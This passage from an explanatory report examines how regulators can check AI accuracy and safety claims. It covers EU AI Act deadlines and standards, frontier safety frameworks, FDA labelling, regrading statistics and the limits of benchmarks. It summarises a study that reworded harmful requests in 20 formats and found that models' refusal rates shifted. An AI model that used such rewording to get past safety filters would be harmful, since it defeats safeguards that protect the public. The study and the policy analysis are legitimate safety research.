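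The wording about failures is also inconsistent. The instructions must cover "known and foreseeable" circumstances that affect accuracy, but "known or foreseeable" ones that create risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Read literally, the first phrase might exclude tax law, where problems are foreseeable but not known because nobody has tested the assistant on it. A provider would be unwise to rely on this reading, since the instructions must also be complete.

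### Later dates and missing standards

Providers do not have to follow these two articles yet. An amending regulation that came into force on July 27, 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the rules apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

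One reason for the delay is that the harmonised standards are late. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission accepts it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following it complies with the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, and information for users. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

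CEN-CENELEC has since finished one standard, which *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. It may make a provider keep better records of its tests, but a quality management standard isn't meant to define what counts as a bad answer.

A draft on accuracy would come closer. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, gives the draft's start date as August 4, 2026, only 16 months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft provides terms, requirements and guidance for accuracy that are not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle whether a correct statement of law with the wrong citation counts as an error. A separate international project on evaluating the accuracy of language systems might settle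 that question. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July, lists that project as unfinished, along with drafts on transparency and on the data that incident reports should contain.

It matters who writes these definitions, because a provider that follows them benefits from the presumption. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

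Official guidance does not fill the gap either. The European Commission released draft guidelines on May 19, 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) only help a provider work out whether its system is high-risk. Guidelines on the requirements themselves are to follow. According to the draft, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

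Until a standard sets the metrics, each provider has to choose its own. Publishing the raw counts is the safest choice, because if a later standard calls for a different denominator, the provider could recalculate the rate without a new test.

### Reports on the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice or show in some other way that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules took effect in August 2025 and that the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament points out that following it does not give developers a presumption of conformity.

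Under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a developer keeps documentation of its model up to date. It gives the relevant parts to companies that build on the model, and to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. The hypothetical provider would be one of those companies, but a court that bought its assistant would not, so the court would depend on what the provider passed on.

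The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds duties for models with systemic risk, roughly those capable of causing very large-scale harm. The main duty, described in the law firm BCLP's summary *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, is to send the AI Office a report before release on how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the model's risks. The developer must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The public may get only a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

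California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 and relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted version for five years.

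New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report an incident to the state. At signing, these requirements were due to begin on January 1, 2027.

California's rule on redactions is worth copying elsewhere. If readers know that a developer removed two pages about a filter for security reasons, they can at least ask a regulator to review those pages. But these laws concern disasters, so none of them would require a report about an AI legal assistant that misquotes one statute in three.

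### What the safety frameworks commit developers to

A published framework helps a regulator only if it contains something the regulator can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In December 2025 the scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

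| Area | Median score | Score with the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, including what companies share with outsiders | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, where other industries have many examples to copy. Analysing AI risks is harder, and even the best practices scored only 39%.

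Vague wording partly explains the low scores. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some had weakened their commitments over time, and without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company revised a commitment sensibly or backed away from it.

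Stelling and colleagues want frameworks to pair a measure of risk with a measure of the safeguards. For the hypothetical filter, a company might commit to this rule: "If the model can guide a beginner through a fraud, the filter must refuse at least 99% of a stated set of fraud requests before release." If refusal coverage were 97%, the company would have to hold back the release, and a regulator could check whether it did. A promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" sets no threshold, so the company could release the assistant with coverage of 97% or even 60%.

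The percentages compare the companies' documents with an ideal from earlier work led by one of the researchers, rather than with legal requirements. They also score what the companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

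### Medical devices in the United States

Regulators of medical devices have had longer to work out what a label should contain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats many diagnostic AI products as devices and, for most of the riskier ones, reviews the evidence and labelling before sale. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will check their own compliance.

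Labels for diagnostic tests commonly give sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. For a filter, sensitivity corresponds to refusal coverage and specificity to 100% minus the over-refusal rate, so doctors face the same base-rate problem as readers of a filter's results. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that labels for AI devices also describe the data behind the performance figures and any known limitations. The guidance included an example model card, a short summary for users.

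A manufacturer can also submit a plan to the FDA that describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Article 13 similarly requires the instructions to describe changes that the provider has already planned. For the hypothetical assistant, such a plan might allow weekly additions to the library of statutes but require a new test on all 500 questions before the provider changes the underlying model.

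Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused. This rule works better for devices than it would for legal research, because hospitals usually notice when a patient is injured, but a false quotation may go unnoticed in a judgment for years.

### What a regulator needs beyond the summary

The AI Act already separates the customer's document from the regulator's. Providers of high-risk AI systems must keep technical documentation for the authorities and describe in it the metrics they used to measure accuracy, as the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes. A regulator can't tell from a description of the metrics alone whether the 12% figure is right.

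A regulator that has the questions, responses and grades could regrade a sample. The most useful answers to check are the 390 that the provider's graders marked correct, because mistakes there make the assistant look better than it is. If the regulator rereads 50 of them and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% on the error rate, or 23 bad answers among the 390. The true total could then be as high as 83 bad answers out of 500, or 17%. This check would take a lawyer perhaps two days and would test the grading better than reading about the method would.

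Regrading cannot reveal whether the provider chose easy questions. For that, someone independent has to write new ones and repeat the test. The regulator then has to allow for chance before accusing anybody:

| Result on 500 new questions | Difference from 12% | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 75 bad answers (15%) | 3 points | −1.2 to 7.2 points |
| 100 bad answers (20%) | 8 points | 3.5 to 12.5 points |

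Only the first result is compatible with the 12% figure being accurate. Harder questions, a stricter grader or a change to the product might explain the second result, rather than deception.

To rule out the last of these, the regulator needs notice of changes. A useful notice would identify the old and new versions, what the provider changed and which tests it reran. If the regulator is in the middle of a test, the notice should arrive before the update.

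Regulators can then use incident reports to check the rate in real use. Suppose the provider claims that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 cites an invented case, and that courts receive 100,000 answers a year. If the claim is true, fewer than 100 of those answers should cite an invented case. If the regulator confirms 160, the claim is false, even if the reports are incomplete, because any answers that users overlooked would only raise the count.

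Forty reports would be much harder to interpret. The rate would be 0.04% if users reported every invented case, but 0.4%, four times the claimed maximum, if they reported one in ten. Incident reports can therefore refute a claim of a low rate, but they can't confirm it unless the regulator also knows how many answers users received and what share of errors they report. The regulator could estimate that share by having someone check every answer in a few courts for a month.

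### What each side lacks in EU sandboxes

Few authorities have staff who could do all this. Authorities can learn in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Every EU country should have at least one sandbox in operation by August 2, 2027.

Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, describe what the three groups in a sandbox know and what they lack:

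| Group | Knows | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies developing AI | How their own system works | Which tests the law calls for, and how to run and interpret them |
| Technical experts who run the tests | How to turn legal requirements into measurements | A ready-made set-up, since each use needs its own tests and thresholds |
| National authorities | The law | Technical expertise, of which some have little or none |

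No single kind of expert can interpret a test result alone. An object-detection system with 99% accuracy might be fine for a security camera that sends alerts but unacceptable for a driverless car that has to detect pedestrians. If the 99% means pedestrians detected, the car would miss 10 of every 1,000. An engineer can measure that rate, but deciding whether it is tolerable for a particular use also requires knowledge of the law and of street conditions.

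The researchers have built a tool that matches legal requirements to tests, runs the tests and reports the results on a shared dashboard. It could save companies time. But their account of what each group lacks comes from their own work assessing AI systems and designing the tool, and they have left a proper evaluation for later. They also have an interest in finding a problem that their tool solves, though the missing standards described above make the problem plausible.

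Countries may also run their sandboxes differently. Landa-Oregi and colleagues cite a European Parliament warning that companies might choose the least strict one. A shared format for test results would make differences in strictness easier to spot, because authorities could compare what they had accepted.

### Whether benchmarks can carry regulation at all

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that test results are mostly not worth giving to regulators, at least as a basis for approving a system before release. The discussion so far has assumed that they are.

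AI test results are harder to generalize than crash test results. Engineers understand the forces in a collision, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model answers as it does. A model may pass by exploiting accidental patterns in the test questions, and nobody can say which small change in real use will make it fail.

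One study took 160 harmful requests from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only the instructions or formatting around it, such as capital letters. It gave every version to 11 models and used an automated grader to mark the 35,200 responses. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20.

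Some of this could be chance. Five points is only eight requests out of 160, and the highest and lowest of 20 scores will differ somewhat even if the wording has no effect. But for the median model, 11 of the 45 pairs of wordings compared differed significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about two. The models were fairly small, and most are now old. Newer ones refuse disguised requests more often, though OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, show that refusals are still far from certain.

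Stanovsky and colleagues propose sorting uses of AI into two tiers instead. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis and legal decisions, would need a human expert in charge and audits of what the system does in practice. Lower-risk uses, such as summarising text, would need clear warnings.

The hypothetical assistant fits both tiers, since it summarises court decisions for people who make legal decisions. The two remedies have known weaknesses. Steven Howe, the lawyer in *Farris*, was a human expert in charge, and he still filed false quotations. Warnings lower trust without making people much better at spotting errors. The audits are the best part of the proposal, but an audit is still a test, with more realistic questions. An auditor has to define a bad answer, choose a sample, grade it and choose a denominator for the rate of bad answers.

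Supporters of better-documented tests can accept most of the criticism and still draw a different conclusion. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) severely criticizes how the industry uses benchmarks, but it also describes what a sound test would involve. Testers first define a broad idea such as reliability for a particular purpose, then design the test to fit that definition and check that the scores reflect it. For a court, the hypothetical provider would have to define a bad answer, show that its test questions resemble those judges ask, and compare its graders' judgments with those of experienced lawyers.

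Many tests skip these steps. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half of the benchmarks relied on a disputed definition or had none, and slightly less than half came with no evidence or argument that they measured what they were supposed to. Documentation would at least let a regulator reject such tests.

The report should also cover who paid for the test and which version of the model was tested. Careful statistics would not have exposed two problems that Branford and Kraft describe. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and the partnership stayed secret until OpenAI had announced its results on it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

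The experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues also supports the other side of the argument, because it is itself a benchmark and it measured the weakness it was meant to expose. A regulator could require every provider to run the same kind of test, putting each request in 20 wordings and reporting the lowest score as well as the average. The test would cover changes in punctuation but would still miss new kinds of variation.

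The disagreement is about whether a regulator needs a guarantee or an estimate. No current test can guarantee how a language model will behave, and the crash-test comparison is right about that. Medicine regulators rely on trials and on reports of harm after approval, and they approve drugs without fully understanding how the drugs work. A documented estimate followed by audits seems good enough for a failure that is fairly common and correctable, such as an outdated quotation.

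For a failure that could kill thousands of people, a regulator has to ask for more than a refusal rate, such as limits on who can use the model or evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. A test of 3,000 requests with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and incident reports would correct that estimate only after the disaster had happened.
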